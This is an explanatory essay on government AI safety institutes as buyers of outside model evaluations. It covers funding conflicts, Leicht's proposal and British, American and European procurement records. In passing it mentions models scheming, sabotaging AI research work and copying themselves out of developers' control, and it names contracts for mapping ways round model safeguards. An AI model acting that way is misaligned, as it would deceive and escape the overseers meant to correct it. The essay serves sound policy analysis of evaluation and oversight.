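# Government AI safety institutes as buyers of model evaluations

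## Who tests AI models and who pays for the tests

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced AI models before releasing them, and outside organisations test some of those models too. These tests, called model evaluations, measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get out of it despite its safeguards. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that run evaluations themselves or have others run them.

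Much of the outside testing of AI models still depends on the model's developer. Sometimes the developer pays the evaluator, and when it doesn't, it often decides how much access to the model the evaluator gets. Under one proposal, government institutes and civil society bodies would commission the evaluations instead. Evaluators would sell them a technical service and have no stake in the policies based on the results.

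### What a model evaluation involves

Officials who want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network can test it with capture the flag, a game people use to practise computer security. The evaluator builds a target computer system and hides a "flag" in it, usually a short string of text. The model gets a set of tools and a program, called a scaffold, that passes its commands to the system and returns the results. It then works on its own until it finds the flag or runs out of attempts. Scoring takes no judgement because the evaluator only has to check whether the model produced the string. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute of its first year, describes extensive use of this format, which suits many skills and levels of difficulty.

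A raw score means little without a comparison, so evaluators give the same tasks to earlier models or to people, either experts or novices depending on whose misuse they worry about. In 2026, for instance, the AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with open weights that anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

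Ministers can use evaluation results, but those results depend on which tasks and comparison models the evaluator chooses, and on how hard it works to draw out each model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator rushed. In its first year, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it was far from reaching the most that a well-motivated attacker could extract from a model. Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the evaluator tunes the set-up on the tasks it later scores, so the institute kept the two sets of tasks separate. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could make any of these choices in a way that favours the result it prefers, without falsifying any numbers.

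Capture the flag is one of the cheaper tests. The institute also has specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model (red teaming), and it runs studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI to measure how much difference AI makes. Its early plan allowed a few days for light automated tests, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting, and several weeks for the most thorough tests. These were targets for a system still being built, but they show why cost matters. The tests that support the strongest conclusions need scarce experts for weeks, often while a developer is waiting to launch.

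An evaluation is also narrower than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims that assures outsiders that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. A model evaluation may supply part of the evidence for an audit, but it doesn't certify anything by itself. The AI Security Institute said in its first year that the science was too young for outside evaluations to serve as certificates of safety.

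### Inside the company, on contract, or outside it

The people best placed to test a model work for its developer. They know how the company trained it, can run it with the safeguards off, and can start long before release. But their employer also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date, which they call a structural conflict of interest.

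Developers also hire outside specialists. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call these contractors second parties. The developer is the first party, and third parties have no commercial or contractual tie to it. They argue that third parties can provide more testers, with more varied backgrounds, than any company team, because thousands of people outside the company are willing to probe a model. The main advantage of third parties, however, is independence. A contractor may be just as careful, but the developer chose it and can decline to hire it again.

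People commonly use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, to mean any organisation separate from the developer that designs or runs evaluations, whoever pays it, so readers can't tell from the term alone who paid. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the developer paid the outside tester, whether it restricted what the tester could disclose, and how much time and what depth of access it allowed.

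Evaluators have tended to give up the most independence in exchange for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments draw only on public information and publicly available products. Evaluators who want more access usually sign an individually negotiated contract whose terms rarely become public, and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from wider access but also know the difficulty at first hand.

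Researchers may need the developer's consent even to test a public product. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and a researcher who goes ahead risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, legal protection for people who test in good faith.

### The government institutes

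Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. It is large for a body of its kind, reporting more than 100 technical staff, £66 million per financial year, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, but did not state how many years the sum covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

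The institute tests some models before release, but only because developers agree to it, as no statute obliges them to. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

The American counterpart, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2024) traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super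 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Like the British institute, it tests unreleased models with their developers' consent.

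The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It has also struggled to keep a director. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST now doubles as acting director, and the centre's staff report informally to the White House.

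By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular models, which are what a buyer of evaluations would mainly want. NIST is still taking comments, until February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task, so ABC News slightly overstated the change when it described a halt to publishing research.

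Of the three institutes, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power to make developers submit their models for testing. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, working through the Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model when it can't tell from documents whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can require access to the model, appoint independent experts to test it, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

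Brundage and colleagues credit voluntary British and American testing before release with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But a developer that agrees to a test this year can refuse one next year, even if the government institutes get bigger budgets.

### Four ways of paying

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to produce FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on FrontierMath for its o3 model. This was a problem even if OpenAI did not cheat, because readers had assumed the benchmark was independent of the company being tested. Bommasani and colleagues cite Epoch's assessment of o3 as a reason to set firm norms for such work before it reaches critical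 areas of safety.

Donors can pay for evaluations instead. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, gets most of its money from donations. It took no fee from OpenAI for evaluating GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. It still needed OpenAI to give it access, and developers have given METR free use of their models. Donors also have opinions about AI, some of them strong, so a sceptic can question their motives as well as a developer's.

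Some governments test models with their own staff, at taxpayers' expense. Two of them tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The British institute included it in the cyber comparison described above, and the American centre completed its own assessment after the release. Because the model's weights are open, neither had to ask Z.ai for access. Z.ai might not accept the American findings, because NIST's list of duties for the centre includes both assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

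Finally, a government can buy evaluations from outside specialists. It decides what question they should answer, invites bids, and pays the winner for the results. In 2025, the European Commission put out a tender for technical help to the AI Office in assessing risks from general-purpose models, including their possible use in chemical and biological attacks. The government needs enough expertise to tell good work from bad, and it may still need the developer to provide access to the model.

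An evaluator may have more than one kind of funder. It can rely on donations and run its tests on computing credits from a developer, or sell to a government one month and to a developer the next. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all these financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some reformers would have developers keep paying for evaluations but have public authorities license the evaluators.

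Every arrangement for testing models and funding the tests gives someone a reason to doubt the results. A campaigner may discount a reassuring result that the developer paid for, and the developer may discount an alarming result from a group whose donors fear AI. Foreign governments may discount any finding from the US government, as may Americans who dislike the administration. The question is which arrangement produces findings that people who distrust each other can all rely on.

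## The case for public and civil society buyers

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, proposed one such arrangement in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay he published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 13 December 2024. He pointed out that many prominent evaluators got their money from the same donors as the groups lobbying for laws based on evaluations. Those groups presented themselves as independent, but in effect they were campaigning for laws that would bring income to their sister organisations.

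Leicht wanted to separate "doing good evals" from "obligating others to order evals". Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit suppliers, less driven by a mission. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation industry would hire them and tell them what to test. Other people could then argue about whether the law should require evaluations. He suggested in a few sentences that this "might be" the way forward, but didn't say where civil society groups would find the money or how the buyers would get access to unreleased models.

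Leicht's concern was political. Evaluators who look for distant or unusual dangers need governments to give their results weight in policy, and they need grants or state contracts to fund their work. Firms that sell narrower checks to businesses have paying customers and often need neither. Opponents of this government support may be able to block it by pointing to the shared donor, without showing that any result is wrong. Leicht didn't accuse any evaluator of bending its findings, so evidence that evaluators are honest wouldn't fully answer his concern.

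### How far the donors overlap

Leicht named no donors, but Open Philanthropy fits his description. It is a large funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Open Philanthropy has called for proposals to improve capability evaluations. It also funded the Center for AI Safety, according to Fortune (2024). The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside safety audits. Donors and developers aren't always separate. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

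*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and their funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was more concentrated than chance would produce. In some cases the developer was one of the funders. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. It supports Leicht's claim that funding is concentrated, but his claim that the same donors also pay for lobbying still rests on cases like Open Philanthropy's.

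Leicht thought the donors had good reasons for their funding. They kept evaluators operating when few others cared about the subject, and they paid for forward-looking tests that the commercial market wouldn't cover. In the February 2025 essay *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht added that many AI safety organisations could get funding only from these few donors. Telling evaluators to find other donors would therefore achieve little, which makes a new kind of customer more attractive.

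He expected sceptics of AI regulation to exploit the donor links, and they have. By September 2026, Curi (2026) had reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators were being attacked for their closeness to effective altruism. This was easy to predict, because Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, had already dismissed SB 1047's supporters in July 2024 with the words "EA just doing EA things".

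### Dan Hendrycks, SB 1047 and Gray Swan

Turning evaluators into businesses carries its own risks. Leicht's example was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who testified on 2 July 2024 for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly with products for testing and securing AI models. A lawyer for the center's lobbying arm said the group had given technical advice on the bill and that Wiener and his staff had made the final decisions. Pirate Wires (2024), a publication hostile to the bill, said the group had effectively written it.

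Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own bill would create. Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would check whether a developer had done what it said it had done, as an accounting firm might, and wouldn't judge whether its tests were good enough. He also said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires countered that an auditor would still need test data, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. The economic argument seems right to me, because a law that makes developers prove they have tested their models will probably help companies that sell tests, even if those companies never audit anyone.

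On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it had no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which was sympathetic to him, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported that he also advised a developer, Elon Musk's xAI, on safety for one dollar a year.

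So Leicht had the facts right, including that Hendrycks "ultimately" remedied the conflict. His claim that the episode "arguably cost a lot of intermediary political support" is harder to check. The bill later passed both houses. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, attributed the technology industry's fierce opposition to fears that the bill would stifle innovation. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). The conflict may have put off some supporters, but these accounts don't show how many.

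The case also supports Leicht's remedy less well than he suggests. Gray Swan was already a for-profit company, and it had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000 to measure models' safeguards and their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Pirate Wires treated that contract as another reason for suspicion, because it brought the company close to regulators who might later write similar laws. Hendrycks dealt with the conflict by giving up his shares. A public buyer that wants the separation Leicht describes would have to find out who owns its suppliers and what those owners are lobbying for.

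### The argument in steps

Leicht's argument, much of which he leaves implicit, has four premises and a conclusion, and a reader could accept some of them without the rest.

1. Evaluators need revenue. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the philanthropic money that has helped to pay for outside tests unpredictable and insufficient. The objection is that donors may soon have plenty. Leicht, in *The Flood*, a 2026 essay, expects employees of AI companies to put large sums into the politics of AI safety once their companies go public, and some of them might fund evaluators too. That would ease the shortage and make the entanglement worse, since the new donors' wealth would come from developers' shares. Evaluators' accounts could settle how much they need, especially if they recorded the work they turned down for lack of money.

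2. Whoever pays shapes the work. An evaluator that depends on repeat orders from developers has a reason to produce favourable assessments, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn. Leicht adds that developers can gain from frightening results too, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking also sounds impressive. Against this, an evaluator's reputation for honesty is a large part of what it sells, and a developer can exert pressure by withholding access without paying anyone. To test the premise, researchers would need to compare findings on the same model by evaluators with different paymasters, or look at older auditing industries with longer records.

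3. Developers and advocates both have a stake in the result. The developer wants to release its model. Advocates for regulation can use an alarming result to argue for a law, and the law then brings evaluators more work. But sharing a donor with a lobbyist doesn't mean taking instructions from one. A donor who fears dangerous AI also has a reason to want accurate tests, since false alarms make people less likely to listen to the next one. Grant agreements would show what donors ask for, and a useful sign would be whether the evaluators they fund publish reassuring results when they get them.

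4. A public buyer has less of a stake. I find this the weakest premise. Governments use AI and promote their national industries, and an institute has its own budget to defend, which probably grows with public alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that the American bodies positioned to evaluate the most advanced models all sit inside the executive branch, which also awards contracts to developers and licenses exports of the chips they need. Civil society groups can have stakes of their own: the Center for AI Safety is one. The best evidence would be institutes publishing findings that embarrassed their own governments.

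5. So public purchase makes findings more credible. Even if the premises hold, this is a claim about readers, who would have to notice who paid, care about it, and trust the government more than the donors. Researchers could show lawmakers and company staff the same finding with different buyers named and ask how far they believe it. They could also look for cases in which a developer or a campaigner accepted an unwelcome result because an institute had commissioned it. Neither Leicht nor Thurnherr and colleagues offer evidence of this kind.

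Donors may also fund a public buyer's evaluations. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, has funded evaluations of AI manipulation that the research groups FAR.AI and Apart Research carry out for the EU AI Office. Apart's $200,000 grant was for a team to produce measurements the Office needed before its enforcement powers took effect. The Office gets help it might otherwise have had to wait for, but donors are still funding the work, so Leicht's critics could draw the same connections as before.

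### What else a public buyer could offer

Regular public orders could give evaluators the confidence to hire. Brundage and colleagues describe only a small number of specialised private evaluators, naming METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and many of these concentrate on particular risks. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies help newcomers by funding specific projects quickly and by taking on some of their legal liability for a few years. Several contributors to their memo work for evaluators or for the British institute, so they have an interest in such support. They also recognise the danger of relying on one public customer. If a government cuts its institute's budget, every evaluator that depends on its orders suffers at once, so they want a mixture of funders and eventually a market that can sustain itself.

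A public buyer could also order tests that nobody else has much reason to want. Leicht thinks publicity currently rewards dramatic demonstrations of what a model can do more than measurements of how often it would do it, because a headline about scheming works almost as well if the model schemes 1% of the time as if it schemes half the time. An institute could pay for measurements of how often models misbehave. It could also look at more ordinary harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people.

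Some tests do not suit outside suppliers. Thurnherr and colleagues, who focus more on who should design tests than on who should run them, would keep some of the work inside government. Their example is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such a test may require classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public. Public purchase is more plausible for the second test because outsiders can design it without classified information and other groups can repeat it.

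The third benefit is comparability. Rival developers can choose different evaluations to cite in their system cards. A single buyer could order the same test for both, with the same tools and elicitation effort, but both developers would have to grant similar access. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that institutes negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also let officials see the terms that developers ask for.

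### Whether a supplier without a mission would look as hard

Leicht's wish for evaluators with "less mission association" has an obvious drawback. A supplier on a fixed fee has done its job even if it finds nothing in the agreed number of days, whereas someone who fears what the model might do has a reason to keep trying after that. The buyer will struggle to tell from the score alone whether the evaluator made that extra effort.

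Thurnherr and colleagues come close to treating a mission as a qualification for designing tests. They argue that the more important it is to prevent a particular harm, the more closely the test designer's incentives should match that goal. They want accountable public bodies to do more of the design themselves where both companies and outside evaluators have other incentives. This is hard to reconcile with leaving evaluations of the most serious risks to a supplier whose main interest is its fee.

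On the other hand, people who are convinced that a danger exists may read too much into an ambiguous result, and a reader can't easily tell whether they were overzealous or just thorough. A buyer who spends money well can also motivate a search, for example by paying a second firm to try where the first one found nothing. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from August 2026, proposes a different commercial motive, which is to make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital if they misjudged a model, so they would have good reason to look hard, at least for harms they would have to pay for.

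I doubt that evaluators have to give up their mission to get the separation Leicht wants. An evaluator could care a great deal about AI risk, disclose its donors and leave lobbying to others. Leicht's 2025 essay recommends something similar for the wider field, with more organisations that do research and refrain from advocacy. Developers already use both non-profit and commercial evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit, access like an employee's, and it is also working with Accenture, a consultancy. A group with a strong mission can meet the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

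### What happened to the proposal by 2026

Leicht returned to the subject in late summer 2026, after a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He wanted the US government to send outside evaluators into AI companies to investigate incidents and to serve as permanent observers. The government could start with memoranda of understanding and move on to contracts. Some evaluators might eventually become federally funded research and development centres, which are private organisations that work for the government under long-term sponsorship.

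He gave several reasons for using outside evaluators. The government lacked the expertise, and if one department built a team, another might win the fight over AI policy and sideline that team. Outside evaluators could work for whichever department won. They already knew the developers' staff, who would be wary of officials, and he thought they would be less intrusive inside a private company than government officials would be.

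Leicht had dropped the for-profit condition and now called the donor-funded METR the closest thing to a complete evaluator and investigator. He also urged people with access to the administration to lobby for evaluators, and asked the rest of the AI safety field to support them. Evaluators would still stay out of advocacy, but his opponents could again draw the connections he had warned about in 2024. He didn't explain the change, but he said that government was running out of time, which may be why he was willing to work with existing organisations.

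He also conceded that evaluators who spend their days with a developer's staff may become too friendly to challenge them. He thought a government mandate would help, because the developer could no longer decide whether to be evaluated. Rotating the evaluators would help a little more. The government would still need some expertise of its own to supervise them, which brings back part of the problem that hiring outsiders was supposed to solve.

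The White House has so far chosen AI developers as the buyers. Under the plan described by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will hire the auditors themselves by 31 December. Yet Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about evaluators' independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their outside testing.

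## What British, American and European institutes have bought

When Leicht proposed in December 2024 that government institutes should hire evaluators, the British institute had been doing something similar for eleven months. Public bodies have to announce most of their larger contracts, so there are official notices of the institutes' purchases, with names, dates and prices. The notices are short and some are carelessly written, but they are the best available evidence of how the proposal works in practice.

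### One purchase from start to finish

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signs contracts for the British institute, which appears as AISI in most of the notices. In August 2024 DSIT invited any company to compete for a contract to help with chemistry and biology tests. The purchase went through most of the usual stages.

A buyer can meet possible suppliers before it opens a competition. DSIT didn't announce such a step for the chemistry and biology work, but DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) is an example from a few months later. The institute invited suppliers to an event in Stratford, London. It wanted firms that could write evaluations, run studies with human participants, build practice networks for cyber tests, or get more capability out of models. It did not want sellers of ordinary AI software. Attending didn't put a company on any approved list.

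Next comes the specification. In DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), published on 13 August, the department offered an estimated £950,000 for a year's work, with a possible six-month extension. It wanted help with the institute's tests of "dual use" chemistry and biology, meaning knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons. The public notice listed only a few of the deliverables:

- calibrating automated graders, the programs that mark a model's answers, so that their marks can be relied on
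- supporting uplift studies
- compliance evaluations, which check whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

Bidders could read the full specification for free on a procurement website. They had a month to reply, and DSIT, which reserved the right not to award a contract, received three bids.

Suppliers may also have to meet security conditions. Under DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a notice about a larger planned purchase, bidders would need Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic protection against online attacks. They would also hold material marked "official-sensitive", which is much less secret than classified weapons research, and would have to follow a security plan written into the agreement. A small research group could meet these conditions, but they probably wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous biological tests, which Thurnherr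 and colleagues would keep inside government anyway.

The consultancy Deloitte won the chemistry and biology contract and signed it on 10 February 2025 for the full £950,000, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). DSIT had asked bidders to hold their offers open for three months after the deadline, but the signing came almost five months after it. DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract about 9% of the work, for laboratory studies.

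Deloitte's job was to write questions or tasks, draw up rubrics for marking them, and find experts, some to answer the questions as a human baseline and others to grade answers. The institute would give detailed guidance on each item. Deloitte's material went into the institute's own collection of automated tests, which its staff can run on one model after another. Although the contract paid for evaluations, it didn't require Deloitte to reach a conclusion about any model.

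### British purchases

The first known purchase came when the institute was about two months old. In January 2024, DSIT agreed to pay £235,084 to FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, for biology evaluations in which the model can use software tools (DSIT, 2024). DSIT awarded the contract without competition because it had concluded that, for technical reasons, only FutureHouse could do the work. The contract was to run for eight weeks, from 5 February to 1 April, according to a companion notice (DSIT, 2024).

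That summer the institute began to build its chemistry and biology collection. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Deloitte beat three other bidders for a £400,000 contract for automated benchmarks covering the "full range" of relevant abilities. Deloitte won this contract before it bid for the larger one in the same field.

In August 2024, Imperial College London's consultancy arm took on a £210,281 contract. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a randomised controlled trial, the method used to test medicines. People with varying levels of biology training would carry out a task in a real laboratory with help from an internet search engine, a state-of-the-art language model or a human expert. If novices with the model did much better than novices with the search engine, the model would be providing help beyond what anyone can already look up. The group with a human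 expert would give an idea of how large that effect is.

In the autumn, DSIT paid Faculty, a London AI company, to map the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" and the ways an attacker might get round them. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) puts the contract's value between £298,000 and £900,000 for four and a half months' work. DSIT didn't publish the names of the systems.

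On 21 October 2024, DSIT awarded Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for evaluations by outsiders, with the aim of "massively" increasing the number in the institute's collection (DSIT, 2025). The contract, titled *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, ended on 31 March 2025. Since Smarter Society's task was to administer the fund, other people presumably built the tests. DSIT did not publish their names or how much of the £2.3 million, if any, went to them.

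Two weeks after that award, the AI Security Institute, which then called itself UK AISI, announced a bounty programme that may have drawn on the same fund. It offered to pay individuals and organisations to build evaluations of how well AI systems act on their own. It also wanted to license scaffolds so that it could test models nearer to their full ability. The institute extended the deadline for first ideas to 14 December because so many people were interested.

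The two largest contracts date from 2025. On 1 July, Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation registered in Eastbourne, signed a contract to be the institute's partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the contract started at an estimated £2.5 million and could reach £5 million. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20%, and "social value", meaning wider benefits to society, 10%. The published description of the work is vague, mentioning only "high quality research and evaluations" to support decision-makers on AI security.

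The other £5 million contract is much more specific. In August 2025, DSIT hired Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, to supply participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people (DSIT, 2025). The uplift studies would average 200 participants for about four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. Most of the other studies would need about 1,000 participants, though one could need as many as 25,000. The institute can write the instructions itself but has to get the volunteers from outside, which is a large part of what makes uplift studies expensive.

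In October 2025, DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk, £63,543 to review the institute's risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). DSIT again invited no competing bids, citing technical reasons. Commissioning an outside review is unusual and to the institute's credit, although it also chose the reviewer.

Some similar DSIT contracts are not examples of an institute buying model evaluations. DSIT paid RAND Europe, a research institute, £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring the risks of AI in critical national infrastructure, which doesn't involve testing models (DSIT, 2026). It also gave the National Physical Laboratory a £10.5 million contract for research that includes how to evaluate highly capable AI, but this was for a separate centre rather than the institute (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026).

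The institute's own contracts total about £15 million over two years, if the Rethink Priorities contract reaches its maximum. The institute's budget is now £66 million a year. Even if several purchases are missing from the notices, the institute probably spends far more on its own staff and computing than on outside evaluators.

This spending is hard to trace. DSIT published the Prolific notice under the title "5000000", the FutureHouse notice under "235084" and the SaferAI notice under "Justification", apparently because someone entered the wrong text in the title field. A journalist who searched for the institute's name to find out who builds the British government's AI tests could miss all three.

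### The £19.5 million framework agreement

In January 2025 DSIT told suppliers that it intended to set up a framework agreement, a standing contract with suppliers approved in advance, so that the institute could order individual jobs quickly. It put the value at £19.5 million over three years.

The plan covered almost everything the institute tests. DSIT wanted suppliers for chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red-teaming and safeguards, crime, persuasion and deception, effects on society, autonomous systems, and models that handle images and sound. It also wanted firms that could provide people for surveys. It invited suppliers to an online meeting on 6 February and expected to open the competition on 1 May.

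DSIT doesn't appear to have gone ahead with the agreement, at least under that name. There is no sign of a later tender or award, and under the January notice, the department had no obligation to hold a tender. The institute kept buying through general government purchasing lists. It found Rethink Priorities and Prolific through the existing list for AI in the summer of 2025, and it hired RAND Europe through a similar arrangement that December.

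Such a list is called a dynamic purchasing system. Suppliers apply to join, and a department can then invite those on the list to bid for a job without advertising it more widely. This gives the institute much of the speed of a framework agreement. But the lists serve the whole public sector and cover AI or research in general, so being on one is weak evidence that a firm can test an advanced model. With its own framework, the institute could have checked suppliers' expertise and security for this kind of work once, and set the same terms for all of them. Evaluators would also have had a better idea of how much work was coming, which matters to a small organisation deciding whether to hire.

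The institute had wanted to encourage such a market. DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, an undated notice from when the institute was still the AI Safety Institute, describes a plan to contract "a series of partners" to develop evaluations and to stimulate safety research outside government. The individual contracts have probably done some of that, but separate competitions are less dependable for a supplier than a three-year agreement.

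### American agreements

In February 2025, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly sells training data to model developers, announced that the American institute had made it the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf. Under the arrangement, which was not a purchase, the company and the institute would write the test criteria together, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, as reported in FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. A developer could then have its model tested once and, if it wished, share the results with institutes around the world.

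FedScoop reported no government payment to Scale AI and didn't report what developers would pay. The announcement presented the arrangement partly as a way to spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. Developers also decided whether the institute would see their results, so they could withhold poor scores. In Leicht's proposal, the public body chooses the question, pays for the work and receives the answer, whereas this institute helped choose the questions but had no right to the results. The arrangement looks more like licensing a private evaluator, an approach several reformers prefer.

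A month later, NIST (2025) sought companies that could develop tests of how well models write software and do AI research. It was also interested in whether models might sabotage such work or copy themselves out of the developer's control. Firms had ten days to respond and needed experience assessing advanced models. This was only market research, and there is no sign that a contract followed.

NIST got further with the chemistry and biology work, which it first advertised on 22 April 2025. On 14 August it chose five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design, SecureBio and Signature Science. The award notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), sets a ceiling of $3 million and provides for one year of work, with options for four more.

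Each supplier got a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders but doesn't commit the government to placing any, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what the suppliers have earned. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page from a company that tracks federal contracts, lists a single order to SecureBio, dated 17 October 2025 and worth $331,800. That amount is about 3% of the American centre's annual budget.

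Signature Science (2025), a Texas scientific consultancy, advertises laboratory uplift studies like the one at Imperial College. It also offers red teaming that includes checking whether a model's dangerous-sounding answers are scientifically correct. A model can confidently give a recipe that wouldn't work, and someone without scientific training might record it as a serious danger.

### The European tender

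The European Commission held one tender for most of what its AI Office needed. It was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and had six lots, each with its own winner. Five lots each deal with a particular kind of risk, and the sixth provides software for testing AI agents.

| Lot | Subject | What is known about the contractors |
|---|---|---|
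| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI leads, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | No lead contractor identified |
| 3 | Loss of control | No lead contractor identified |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI is a subcontractor; no lead identified |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group leads |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing agents | No lead contractor identified |

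The winners that have identified themselves haven't disclosed the value of their lots. An even split would give each about €1.5 million for three years. That isn't much for work on this scale, given that the British institute set aside £5 million for study participants alone.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender gives the contractors in the first five lots broadly similar duties. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, then suggest thresholds, which are the test results that should prompt action. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents, and carry out red teaming or uplift studies when it asks. These duties involve contractors more in the buyer's judgements than Deloitte's question-writing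 did in Britain, because suggesting a threshold partly means judging how much risk to accept.

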